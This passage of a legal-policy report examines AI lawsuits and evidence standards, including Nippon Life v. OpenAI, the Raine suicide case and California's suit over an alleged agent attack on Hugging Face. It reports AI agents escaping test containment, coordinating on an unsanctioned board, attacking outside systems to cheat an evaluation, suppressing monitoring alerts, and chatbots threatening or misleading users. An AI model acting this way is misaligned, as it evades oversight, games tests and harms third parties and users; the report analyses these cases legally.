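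Roger Parloff's *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) covers the July hearing on whether the designation was a punishment for speech. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on August 27 and called the government's record "slim" in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). According to The Washington Times (2026), she also found that officials had produced most of their justification after the fact. This finding matters because a court reviews an agency's decision on the reasons and evidence the agency had at the time.

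Lin held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair process before acting. MLex's *Trump administration actions against Anthropic 'illegal and baseless,' US judge rules* (2026) quotes her as accepting that officials deserve deference on national security. But she wrote that the "empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" for punishing critics (Law&Crime). Her order permanently blocked the designation but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk.

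The D.C. Circuit had signalled a different attitude in April, when Anthropic asked it to suspend the other designation until it could rule. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), three judges refused, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing how the military buys AI during an active conflict. The order decided only whether to suspend the designation in the meantime. The same judges, Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, heard the full argument in May, according to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law.

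On September 25 the court upheld the designation two to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Because one judge dissented, the ruling is weak support for a settled finding about Claude.

The two rulings can both stand. A retaliation claim depends mainly on the government's motive, and a real security risk helps the government only if it can show that it would have acted the same way without the speech. In a review for substantial support, the court decides whether a reasonable official could have found a risk in the record, and a poor motive does not necessarily defeat that finding. The wording of the statutes also differs. One refers to "an adversary", a term that is hard to apply to an American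 company that wants limits on the use of its product. The other refers to "any person", which certainly includes such a company.

Motive can matter in ordinary judicial review of agency decisions too. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court sent back the government's plan to ask about citizenship in the census because the official reason appeared "contrived". But it also said that courts should not overturn a decision merely because the official had unstated reasons as well. A judge who thinks the security rationale was invented, which is easier to suspect when the agency's record is thin, will follow the first point, while one who thinks it is genuine but politically convenient will follow the second.

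On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, The Next Web reported that month. The September ruling still stood in mid-November, so the company remained designated under one statute while a permanent order blocked its designation under the other.

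## Lawsuits that quote the companies' own claims

Anthropic's announcement about Claude Mythos Preview later helped the government justify restricting the company's newer models. Plaintiffs in four ordinary lawsuits from 2025 and 2026 similarly quoted AI developers' test scores, safety reports and interviews to show what the companies knew or had promised. No court appears to have decided whether the allegations in any of the four cases are true.

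### Why a company's own words help its opponent

Courts normally exclude hearsay, but under Rule 801(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an opposing party's out-of-court statement does not count as hearsay. Suppose the maker of Model K, the imaginary model that took the electricians' exam, reports that K often misreads wiring diagrams, and a homeowner sues the company after a fire. The homeowner can offer the report as proof that K misreads diagrams. The company cannot use the rule to bring in its own favourable reports, because the rule covers only statements offered against the party that made them.

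The rule covers statements in a company's publications, statements by people it authorised to speak for it, statements employees made about their work while they held the job, and other people's statements that the company adopted as true. The homeowner does not have to show that the speaker was reliable or had first-hand knowledge. A chief executive's guess in an interview can therefore reach a jury more easily than a careful benchmark, which usually needs an expert who satisfies Rule 702. But the guess does not bind the company, which can tell the jury that the executive was speaking loosely. Only a formal admission in the lawsuit, such as one in the company's written answer, is binding.

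Three of the four cases are in California state courts. California's evidence code leads to much the same result, except that an employee's remark counts only if the company had authorised them to speak on the subject. A chief executive's interview would normally qualify, while an engineer's post on social media might not.

The hearsay rule does not apply when plaintiffs quote a statement for a purpose other than proving it true. For example, a state may quote a company's promise to supervise its tests closely to argue that the promise was deceptive. A plaintiff may also quote a warning only to show that the company knew of a danger.

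News stories are harder to use. When a newspaper quotes an executive, the opposing-party rule covers the executive's words but not the reporter's claim that the executive said them. At trial, the plaintiff would need a recording, the reporter's testimony or the company's agreement that the quotation is accurate.

None of this matters when a plaintiff files the complaint, because a complaint is not evidence. A federal judge asks only whether the alleged facts make the claim plausible. A California judge assumes the facts are true and asks whether they would amount to a legal claim. A company's own words are still useful in a complaint, because lawyers can quote them without guessing. In a separate suit against OpenAI, the Florida Attorney General alleged the company's public statements "upon personal knowledge" and everything else "upon information and belief", which means the state believes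 those other allegations but has not confirmed them first-hand.

### Nippon Life and the score of 297

Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim against the insurer Nippon Life Insurance Company of America in January 2024. A year later she wanted to reopen it, and her lawyer told her she could not. According to the complaint that Nippon Life (2026) filed against OpenAI in federal court in Chicago in March, ChatGPT told her the lawyer was manipulating her. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write dozens of filings, one of which cited a nonexistent case. Nippon accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement, helping Dela Torre abuse the courts, and practising law without a licence. It wants $300,000 for its costs and $10 million in punitive damages.

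Nippon mentions the bar exam in one sentence, which says that ChatGPT passed "with a combined score of 297" but has no licence to practise in Illinois or anywhere else. Nippon gives no source for the score, which is the one Katz and colleagues reported for GPT-4. ChatGPT failed the same exam. OpenAI's own report gives 298, so the 297 is not OpenAI's statement, and Nippon could use it under the opposing-party rule only by showing that OpenAI had adopted it. By January 2025, ChatGPT ran on newer models and could probably pass, but Nippon's number is not evidence of that.

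The score also adds little to Nippon's legal claim. Illinois bars people from practising law without a licence, however skilled they are, so the claim would be just as strong if ChatGPT had failed the exam. Two paragraphs later, Nippon cites *Mata v. Avianca* as evidence that ChatGPT invents cases. A system can pass an exam and still invent cases, and its tendency to invent them is more relevant to what happened to Nippon.

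Commentators made the sentence stronger when they repeated it. PYMNTS, a business news site, cited a Reuters report and wrote that OpenAI "has demonstrated" that ChatGPT can pass the bar exam. The National Law Review wrote of OpenAI's "widely publicized demonstrations", and the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, said the complaint mentions OpenAI's marketing of the result. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* went furthest, reporting that Nippon had identified the bar exam claim as a direct cause of Dela Torre's belief that ChatGPT could act as her lawyer. Nippon alleged none of this. The closest it came was to quote her description of ChatGPT as a tool designed for people without lawyers. Readers of these articles could easily conclude that a claim from 2023 had misled a real person, but nobody in the case has yet alleged that.

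OpenAI asked the judge in May 2026 to dismiss the suit. The company called ChatGPT "a helpful tool and research aid" that improves access to the courts, and pointed out that users agree not to treat its answers as professional advice, RTÉ reported. It also argued that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself with ChatGPT's help, and that the quality of her arguments was a matter for the judge in her own cases (The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice*). The point about access has some merit. Georgetown Law's *GPT, Esquire* compares chatbots with the printed form books that people without lawyers have long used, though chatbots, unlike form books, can produce convincing arguments that are wrong.

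Nippon has to show intent, so OpenAI also argued that ChatGPT cannot know or want anything, because it only predicts a likely sequence of words. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, accuses the company of contradicting itself by describing a product that writes legal briefs but cannot give legal advice. The two positions are less contradictory than Kalish suggests, because a program can be useful without having intentions. Nippon's better reply is that the defendant is not ChatGPT but OpenAI, which trained the product and monitored its users' chats.

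Nippon then filed a motion quoting OpenAI's account of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI wrote that its agents were "hyperfocused" on a goal, were "going to extreme lengths" to reach it, and had acted to "cheat the evaluation". This is hard to reconcile with the view that such systems merely predict text, and since OpenAI wrote it, Nippon can offer it as evidence. But those agents were experimental models on a hacking test in 2026, while Dela Torre used a consumer chatbot in 2025. Nippon is attributing one system's behaviour to another, as people did when they credited ChatGPT with GPT-4's exam result.

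A judge deciding a motion to dismiss normally looks only at the complaint and the documents it relies on, so the judge may not consider the incident report unless Nippon amends its complaint. The motion was still pending when Kalish wrote in October. He noted that Nippon had sued under a statute aimed at unlicensed individuals instead of the Illinois law that bans corporations from practising law. The judge might therefore decide the licensing claim without considering what ChatGPT can do.

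### Raine and the accuracy of a safety filter

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. He had discussed his suicidal thoughts with ChatGPT for months. Their lawyers used accuracy figures in two ways.

The first concerned OpenAI's moderation tool, a program that scans messages for harmful content. The lawyers cited OpenAI's claim that the tool could detect self-harm content with up to 99.8 percent accuracy, and alleged that it had flagged 377 of Adam's messages, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence. They argued that OpenAI could see the danger and did not stop the conversations. The family benefits if the tool works as well as OpenAI claimed, whereas in most disputes over a capability claim, the other side tries to show that the product is worse than its maker said.

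The 99.8 percent figure is weak evidence by itself. Suppose one message in 500 concerns self-harm. A tool that never flags anything would be 99.8 percent accurate and miss every such message. To judge OpenAI's tool, a reader needs to know how many dangerous messages it catches and how many harmless ones it flags. The 377 flags, if the family proves them, are much better evidence because they show what the tool did in this case. The lawyers also alleged that the tool had rated the last image Adam sent as posing no risk of self-harm, which would suggest that it was unreliable at the most important moment.

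The second use concerned GPT-4o, the model that Adam talked to. The lawyers alleged that it had a perfect score on a self-harm test when OpenAI used single messages, but scored 73.5 percent when the company later tested it on longer conversations. The single-message test has limited external validity because it cannot show how a model behaves after months of conversation. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post acknowledging that its safeguards could become less reliable in long interactions, and the family can offer that statement as evidence against the company.

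OpenAI denied responsibility in its formal answer that November. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to sources of help more than 100 times, that he had bypassed its safeguards in breach of its terms of use, and that he had been at risk before he started using ChatGPT. The first point is also a count taken from his chats, and a jury would need to see the surrounding messages to interpret either count. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) still listed suits over users' suicides among the cases OpenAI faced in November 2026.

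### Five developers and the footnotes

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco and asked the court to stop them from developing the most advanced AI models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* opens with incidents in which AI agents attacked outside systems. It then says "Defendants tell us" their technology poses catastrophic risks, and quotes the companies' executives.

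Only 3 of the first 15 footnotes cite something a defendant or its executive published. Ten cite news organisations or magazines, and the other two cite an article from a Stanford University research institute. The table traces six of the statements.

| Statement in the complaint | What the footnote cites | More direct source |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind: human-level AI is plausible by 2030 and could "permanently destroy humanity" | A Fortune story | DeepMind's own 145-page paper |
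| Dario Amodei, Anthropic: about a 25 percent chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" | A Yahoo News story | A recording of the interview |
| Sam Altman, 2015: AI will "probably most likely" end the world | The Stanford article, from 2024 | A recording of the event |
| Altman, 2016: he prepares for survival because AI might attack | A New Yorker profile | The reporter's notes or recording |
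| Altman, 2015: superhuman AI is probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence | Altman's blog | None needed |
| Anthropic, 2026: the insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident | Anthropic's securities filing | None needed |

DeepMind's paper is the only research paper in this group, and the nonprofits cited press coverage of it although anyone can read the paper online. The summary is fair, because the paper discusses severe harms and treats 2030 as plausible. But it gives the destruction of humanity as a clear example of severe harm, not as a forecast, a difference that a headline doesn't convey.

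The New Yorker quotation lost more of its context. Altman was talking about several ways the world might end, including an engineered virus and a nuclear war over scarce resources, but the nonprofits quoted only the part about AI. They also wrote that the threat behind Amodei's 25 percent "includes the potential for a large-scale biological attack", but the footnote for that part cites a Reuters story about a July 2023 Senate hearing, two years before he gave the estimate.

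Some of the quotations may also fail the opposing-party rule. OpenAI did not exist until December 2015, so Altman was not speaking for it in his February 2015 blog post or when he made the remark about the end of the world. The nonprofits also quote Elon Musk comparing AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014, years before SpaceX had an AI business. The securities filing is much stronger evidence, because Anthropic published it in its own name, two days before the suit, under laws that punish misleading investors. However, companies list every risk they can think of in such filings, so saying that something "could" happen does not mean they predict it will.

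Amodei's 25 percent figure is good evidence that he thinks the danger is serious, and therefore that Anthropic knew of it. But it isn't a measurement, and nobody can check it as they could check a benchmark score. A judge could accept that Anthropic knew of the risk and still need other evidence of how large it is.

Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five ways in which the nonprofits allege that the defendants break the law. Three involve releasing systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack third parties or can escape their developers' control. The other two are pursuing AI that improves itself and AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. These two are plans rather than incidents, and it is hard to see which existing law they break. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, private plaintiffs must also have lost money or property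 because of the practice they challenge. The California Supreme Court accepted in 2023 that an advocacy group can meet this test by diverting staff time to fight a harmful practice, so the nonprofits may have standing, but the defendants will probably contest it. By November 13, Meta had declined to comment, the other companies had not replied to Reuters, and no defendant had filed a response in court.

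### California's case that the attack was foreseeable

Four days later California sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" in the introduction to the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. It argues that OpenAI knew its models could hack, removed safeguards while training and testing them, and used a flawed test environment without proper oversight. It accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of unfair competition, partly by misleading the public about its precautions. The state makes these allegations on information and belief.

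Foreseeability depends mainly on what OpenAI knew, or should have known, before the attack. The state's evidence comes from different dates, so some of it is more relevant to that question than the rest.

| Evidence | When it dates from | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's public warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks | Nearly ten years up to the attack | OpenAI knew the general danger |
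| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its published safety policy, which the state says called for continuous monitoring | Before the attack | OpenAI had set a standard and allegedly did not meet it |
| Signs that agents had escaped and were misusing outsiders' resources | The weeks before the attack | OpenAI had a specific warning, if the state proves that it saw or should have seen the signs |
| More than 80 losses of control during testing | OpenAI told the state after the attack | How often it happened, but the introduction doesn't say how many came before July |
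| OpenAI's reports that agents had suppressed monitoring alerts and that more capable models are harder to supervise | October and November 2026 | The danger continues, which supports a court order about future tests |

The signs from the weeks before the attack matter most, but the state has so far published the least about them. OpenAI's policy matters too, because a company that has written down a precaution will find it hard to argue that nobody could have thought of it. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes reports from October and November, which cannot show what the company foresaw in July.

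The count of 80 has already changed in the retelling. The state alleges that OpenAI "has lost control of its autonomous AI agents over 80 times during testing", but its press release says "at least 80", a difference noted in Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). In TheWrap, A.J. Katz's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (2026) says agents "escaped containment more than 80 times". The complaint's introduction does not define loss of control, which might mean an escape or an agent's use of a permitted connection for a forbidden purpose. A ChatGPT-written summary of the complaint in Hetzscholdt's blog post *California sued OpenAI* (2026) says OpenAI had made 27 incidents public. If that is right, the gap between 27 and 80 would support the state's claim that the company was not open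 about the problem more than its claim about foreseeability.

### How METR's investigation fits in

METR, the testing group that ran the TaskRabbit trial under its former name, published an investigation of the attack in August 2026. The group reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep separate, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. According to Headwaters Wire, California's complaint includes the same two figures, along with roughly 17,600 hostile actions over two and a half days.

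The state can use these numbers to help show that OpenAI's monitoring failed, since hundreds of agents cooperated for days before the company noticed. According to the broadcaster KQED, Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion itself days before OpenAI linked it to OpenAI's testing. But METR was investigating what happened in July, so its figures do not establish what OpenAI knew in June.

METR also found that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test, not to steal the answers. OpenAI could argue from this that nobody would have expected a test about hacking to lead agents to target another company for information about scoring. The state could answer that researchers have known for years that models look for ways to raise their scores without doing the task, so a developer that gives such models hacking skills and weak containment should expect them to try to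 get past it. The state's argument seems stronger, because foreseeability concerns the general kind of harm, not every detail of how it happened.

METR is not a party to the case, so its report is hearsay if the state offers it to prove the figures. In a statement that Smalley quotes, OpenAI said that, among other responses, it had "commissioned and published a separate independent report". If that is METR's, the state might overcome the hearsay problem by arguing that OpenAI authorised or adopted the findings. But publishing a report does not mean agreeing with all of it, so it would be safer for the state to call METR's investigators as witnesses. They could explain how they counted the agents, and OpenAI could question them about it.

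OpenAI could also cite other companies' practices as evidence that it was as careful as its competitors. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR has told Congress that many developers mainly use other AI systems to watch models under test, or instructions in the prompt to restrain them. Courts treat common practice as relevant but not decisive, because a whole industry can be careless.

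OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. His complaint about fairness has some force, since Anthropic, Google and Meta have confirmed similar incidents. But it could hurt OpenAI's defence, because a problem that every lab had identified before July would have been easy to foresee. Pusateri also cited the technical and independent reports that OpenAI published after the attack and its stronger safeguards. California accuses the company of answering subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts" and little else. The state wants a court order, the surrender of profits and penalties of $2,500 for each violation. As of late November, the case had only just begun and no court had ruled on any of it.

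### Will companies publish less?

These cases give developers a reason to be less candid. OpenAI described its agents vividly in an account of a security failure, and an insurer quoted the description in a dispute about a disability settlement. In the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), state attorneys general demanded documents using phrases that appear to come from OpenAI's account. A lawyer reviewing the next incident report would probably delete words like "hyperfocused", and the public would learn a little less about how the agents behaved.

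Warnings can also lead to lawsuits against companies that agree to slow down. In September 2026, AI users sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google for publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier" by slowing development, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. The users claimed that the slowdown was an illegal agreement between competitors, while the nonprofits are suing some of the same companies for not stopping development.

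Publishing less also carries legal risk, though. California got the count of more than 80 incidents by investigating, not from a blog post, and now uses the company's alleged secrecy against it. Once a case survives the first motions, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents, which are often more damaging than published ones because nobody wrote them for outsiders. A company can avoid creating such records only by testing less, which would make its product more dangerous and its defence weaker.

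Disclosure laws further reduce the incentive to withhold information. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety plan and follow it, and Anthropic had to describe its risks to investors before selling shares. A company cannot respond to lawsuits by withholding what the law requires it to publish. But most of the details that have been useful in this report's cases, such as a footnote on how a test worked or a frank account of a failure, go beyond what these laws require.

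Such lawsuits are likely to make developers publish vaguer claims. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaching SB 53 by releasing a model without following its own safety plan. According to Fortune (2026), the group argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear wording in the plan before the release. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, noted that the law lets a developer adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice". A developer that expects to be sued over its plan will therefore probably choose one that promises little.

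Disclosure laws also change who gets the information. SB 53 exempts developers' reports of serious incidents to the state from California's public records law, and under the EU's Code of Practice the full test reports go to the AI Office. Attorneys general and regulators may know more than they did before 2025, while insurers, parents, nonprofits and independent researchers may know less.

Some developers have asked for compulsory rules. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI wanted the law to require monitoring of new models during training and testing, according to Fortune (2026). A company has an interest in such a rule even if it expects lawsuits, because a duty on all developers removes the disadvantage of being the most open one. OpenAI has also tried to limit the number of separate duties, asking California in a letter to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's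 Code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency (OpenAI, 2025).

Lawmakers could also protect the disclosures from use in lawsuits. Federal law bars parties from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in suits for damages, so that investigators can find the cause of a crash without deciding who pays. Evidence law already contains a narrower protection. A plaintiff generally cannot use a repair made after an accident to prove that the defendant was at fault, so OpenAI's stronger safeguards should not count against it. Many courts do not extend that protection to the investigation that led to the repair. Protecting AI incident reports would make companies more willing to write them, but it would also deprive people harmed by the incidents of some of the best evidence.

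## Proposals for a standard of proof

No court or legislature has settled how much proof a claim about AI ability needs before an official acts on it. Judges, scholars, companies and members of Congress have offered five main answers. Some apply to trials and others to legislation, so a person can support one of each without contradiction.

### Rely on the existing rules

Lawyers who oppose a new standard trust the two sides of a case to expose weak evidence. In *Daubert*, Justice Blackmun called cross-examination, contrary evidence and careful jury instructions the "traditional and appropriate means of attacking shaky but admissible evidence". The Justice Department took a similar view when it opposed every version of proposed Rule 707.

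Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, has made the equivalent argument about regulation. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes his view that lawmakers should leave the "existing regulatory regime" alone until they understand the marginal risks of AI, meaning the risks it adds to those of ordinary computer systems.

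Cross-examination needs a witness, however, and many of the claims that influenced officials had none. Nobody could question the source of a sentence in the Chief Justice's annual report or a California committee briefing. The person asking the questions also needs information. Britain's Post Office managers could dispute the Horizon accounts in court, but the Post Office and Fujitsu had the error logs.

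Defenders of the existing rules can point out that judges can already order a party to disclose its software, appoint an independent expert, or ask both sides to comment on a general fact before relying on it. But a judge has to notice the problem before using these remedies, and "AI can pass the bar exam" does not look like a statement that needs a hearing. The existing rules work best when two well-funded parties are fighting over evidence that could decide the case, such as a DNA match.

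Casado's test is reasonable for existing models, because uplift studies can estimate what those models add. Casper and colleagues point out that any estimate of marginal risk from future models will be partly speculative, so a lawmaker who waits for a firm estimate may wait indefinitely.

### Validate the test first

In *The Benchmark Trap*, Jason Branford and Angelie Kraft argue that a lack of construct validity makes many benchmarks "largely useless, misleading". They recommend that researchers define an ability before trying to measure it.

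Suppose the researchers testing Model K, the imaginary model that took the electricians' exam, wanted to measure "electrical competence". An employer might mean speed by this, and a licensing board might mean safety. The researchers would have to choose one meaning for one purpose, such as recognising code violations from a written description of a house, then write questions to fit that meaning and check that they measured it. K's researchers instead started with an existing exam and named the result afterwards.

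Under this legal standard, a judge or regulator would ignore a benchmark until somebody had validated it. PCAST, the White House's science advisers, similarly called for forensic methods to have foundational validity.

The main difficulty is that benchmarks wear out, as Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, show with a simple model:

s = q + ξ + ε / B

Here s is a system's score, q is its true quality, ξ is any systematic bias (from leaked questions, for example), ε is random noise and B is the benchmark's validity. Questions separate good systems from better ones only while they are about as hard as the best systems can manage. As systems improve, more questions become too easy, so B falls and the noise term grows.

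Suppose two models have true qualities of 90 and 80, and a new benchmark scores each with noise that has a standard deviation of 4 points. With no systematic bias, the weaker model will outscore the stronger one about 4 percent of the time. If validity falls by half, the noise doubles to 8 points and the ranking is wrong about 19 percent of the time. Esposito and Zhang cite SuperGLUE, a language benchmark on which models passed human performance within 18 months, before a two-year validation study would have finished.

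A strict rule would also keep out evidence of both danger and usefulness. A regulator worried about viruses would have to ignore the virology test along with the weaker MIT exercise.

The best reply is that a test is valid or invalid only for a particular conclusion. K's score proves that K answered 80 of 100 questions, but anyone who concludes from it that K is a competent electrician has to supply the missing evidence, as Rule 702 requires of an expert. Under this milder version, the proof required increases with the strength of the claim.

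To check a benchmark's validity, the opposing party will want to see its questions, but developers can train on them once they are public. Esposito and Zhang therefore recommend publishing how a benchmark works while keeping its questions secret and replacing them regularly. A court could let the opposing party's expert read the questions under a confidentiality order. For its classified benchmark, the US government keeps both the method and the questions secret.

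### Make the speaker answer for the claim

Advertising law already requires sellers to have evidence before they make a claim. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a weaker duty for AI developers in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which they introduced in the House on July 23. Developers of the largest models would have to publish a report with each new one, including the results of any tests for catastrophic risk. They could not "knowingly make an inaccurate statement" in the report or convey a false impression, and a violation could cost up to $1 million a day.

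Because the rule covers only claims a developer "knowingly" makes falsely, a developer that never checked its claim would probably escape the penalty. Under the FTC's rule, failing to check is itself the violation.

Casper and colleagues propose holding developers accountable through documents. They list 15 duties for governments to consider, including risk assessments, incident reports, security descriptions and shutdown plans. Regulators would see the full documents, and the public would see a redacted version. Courts could then compare a defendant's precautions with those of its competitors. The researchers expect companies to take more care if they know that a judge may read the documents. In February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions they reviewed, including the United States and the EU, had given courts the power to make that comparison.

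Companies may respond by writing less down. Casper and colleagues quote a legal guide warning that an engineer's email to a supervisor about a design flaw may later implicate the company in a lawsuit. They conclude that documentation has to be compulsory, because under a voluntary system the most candid company takes the greatest legal risk. Compulsory documents can still be vague, so regulators would also have to specify what a test report must contain, as the EU's Code of Practice does.

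This approach also reaches only some speakers. The Constitution protects members of Congress from lawsuits over what they say in debate, judges are immune from lawsuits over their opinions, and a newspaper can misreport a percentile in good faith without penalty. Holding speakers responsible would help most when the developer's own wording was at fault, as when OpenAI wrote "test takers" without saying which ones.

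### Have independent evaluators certify the result

OpenAI advertised its o3 model in December 2024 partly on its score on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's difficult mathematics benchmark. According to *The Benchmark Trap*, OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, the two organisations had agreed to keep the funding secret until o3's release, and OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the questions. Outsiders had to trust that promise, though none of this proves that OpenAI cheated. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said the company's Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" because the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

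Independent evaluators would reduce such doubts, and two draft laws of 2026 would give them a formal role. One is the FRONTIER Act, and the other is a draft that Anthropic circulated privately in Congress until Politico published it on October 16. The table compares the two, using the text of the FRONTIER Act and accounts of Anthropic's draft in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) and Hashim's *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026).

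| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate | Organisations that the Commerce Department licenses after checking their independence and methods | Organisations that register with the department and certify themselves |
| Who hires them | The developer, under conflict-of-interest rules | The developer may pay, if the payment does not depend on the results |
| Standards for testing | The department sets minimum requirements | None, and the department gets no power to set them |
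| Warning of an imminent catastrophe | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Who can stop a model | The commerce secretary, by emergency order | A federal court, if the department asks |
| Effect on state laws | Overrides state rules on safety disclosure, audits and incident reports | Similar, and also stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |

Fathom (2026), an organisation that promotes independent verification, welcomed the FRONTIER Act as the start of a competitive market in verifiers. Critics of Anthropic's version worry about such competition. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who expects self-certified auditors to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

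Licensing reduces that danger but does not remove it, because under the FRONTIER Act developers would still choose and pay their own verifiers, who would have a reason to please them. The bill would also shield verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim could prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The main check on verifiers would be the threat of losing their licence, which the department must revoke on grounds that include new technology making their methods obsolete.

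The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports industry complaints about an "aggressive auditing regime" in an earlier draft. Government testers would avoid the conflict of interest over payment, but they have interests of their own, as the commerce secretary's triumphant announcement about DeepSeek showed.

A verifier under the FRONTIER Act would judge whether a company's precautions are adequate, which the bill defines as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The certificate would not establish that K can do an electrician's work, although a sales department might present it that way.

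### Act on weaker evidence where harm could be severe

The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 describes two ways of easing the "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting early on limited evidence and waiting until it may be too late. Governments can prepare measures that take effect when specific warning signs appear, or they can require developers to provide evidence of safety before releasing a model.

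Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers gave a more cautious answer in a 2024 article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They argued that lawmakers should adopt "highly committal" policies only when the evidence of risk meets a high standard. They also called for research on marginal risk and a plan matching policies to different circumstances.

Casper and colleagues reply that such a standard can prevent people from collecting the evidence it demands. Companies hold much of the evidence and have little reason to publish it. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and Microsoft never published a report explaining why. Officials who wait for published evidence will therefore underestimate the risks that companies prefer not to discuss.

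One proposal sets different standards for two kinds of rule. A substantive rule limits what a developer may do, like a ban on a food ingredient. A process rule governs how the developer works or what it must record, like a requirement to print nutrition labels. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because that rule will produce better evidence.

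Bommasani's group could accept most of this, since a reporting duty is hardly "highly committal". *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, their updated article in *Science* in 2025, argued that policy should speed up the production of evidence. Its authors include Li, Cuéllar and Chayes, who led the California report, and California then passed a law consisting largely of process rules. The remaining disagreement is partly about trust. Casper and colleagues complain that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors, including Meta's vice president for AI research, had undisclosed ties to companies. Those ties are a good reason to read the argument carefully, but they don't make it wrong.

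Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence about AI with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' calls for more research. The comparison shows that companies can use uncertainty to delay regulation. But because the danger proved real in both cases, legislators cannot learn from them how often industries that asked for more evidence were right.

Other critics reject the whole approach. In a leaked draft of a presidential order, quoted in *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*, White House drafters wrote that California's SB 53 rested on a "purely speculative suspicion". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can estimate the probability of a disaster caused by human-level AI, because there are no past cases to check the estimate against. A related fear is that reporting duties will lead to harsher rules. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen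 only if the reports persuaded lawmakers. That is a good defence of compulsory reports, but it does not help an official who wants to take a model off the market.

### False alarms and missed dangers

Suppose officials think a model has a probability p of being dangerous. If they block a harmless model, the public and the company lose F. If they allow a dangerous one, the public loses M. Blocking has the lower expected cost when

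p > F / (F + M)

If both mistakes cost the same, the threshold is 50 percent, roughly the ordinary standard in a civil trial. If blocking the model for a few weeks would cost $200 million and the danger is a $1 billion cyberattack, the threshold falls to about 17 percent. For a $100 billion disaster, it is about 0.2 percent. If the potential harm is unlimited, as some people believe it is for permanent loss of control of AI, almost any suspicion justifies a block. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest here, because the decision depends on a tiny probability that nobody can measure.

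Anthropic's draft would put the burden of proof on the Commerce Department, which would have to persuade a federal judge that a model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The judge would not defer to the department or to the evaluators. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) omits "seriously" from the injury threshold, which makes the government's power sound broader than it was in the draft.

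The judge would also have to consider the harm a block would do to the developer, its users and the public. According to Hashim, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not require the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. In the formula's terms, the judge would have to consider F, but would have to consider M only in finding a risk of mass casualties or enormous damage. The same threshold would apply to 60 injuries and to a pandemic.

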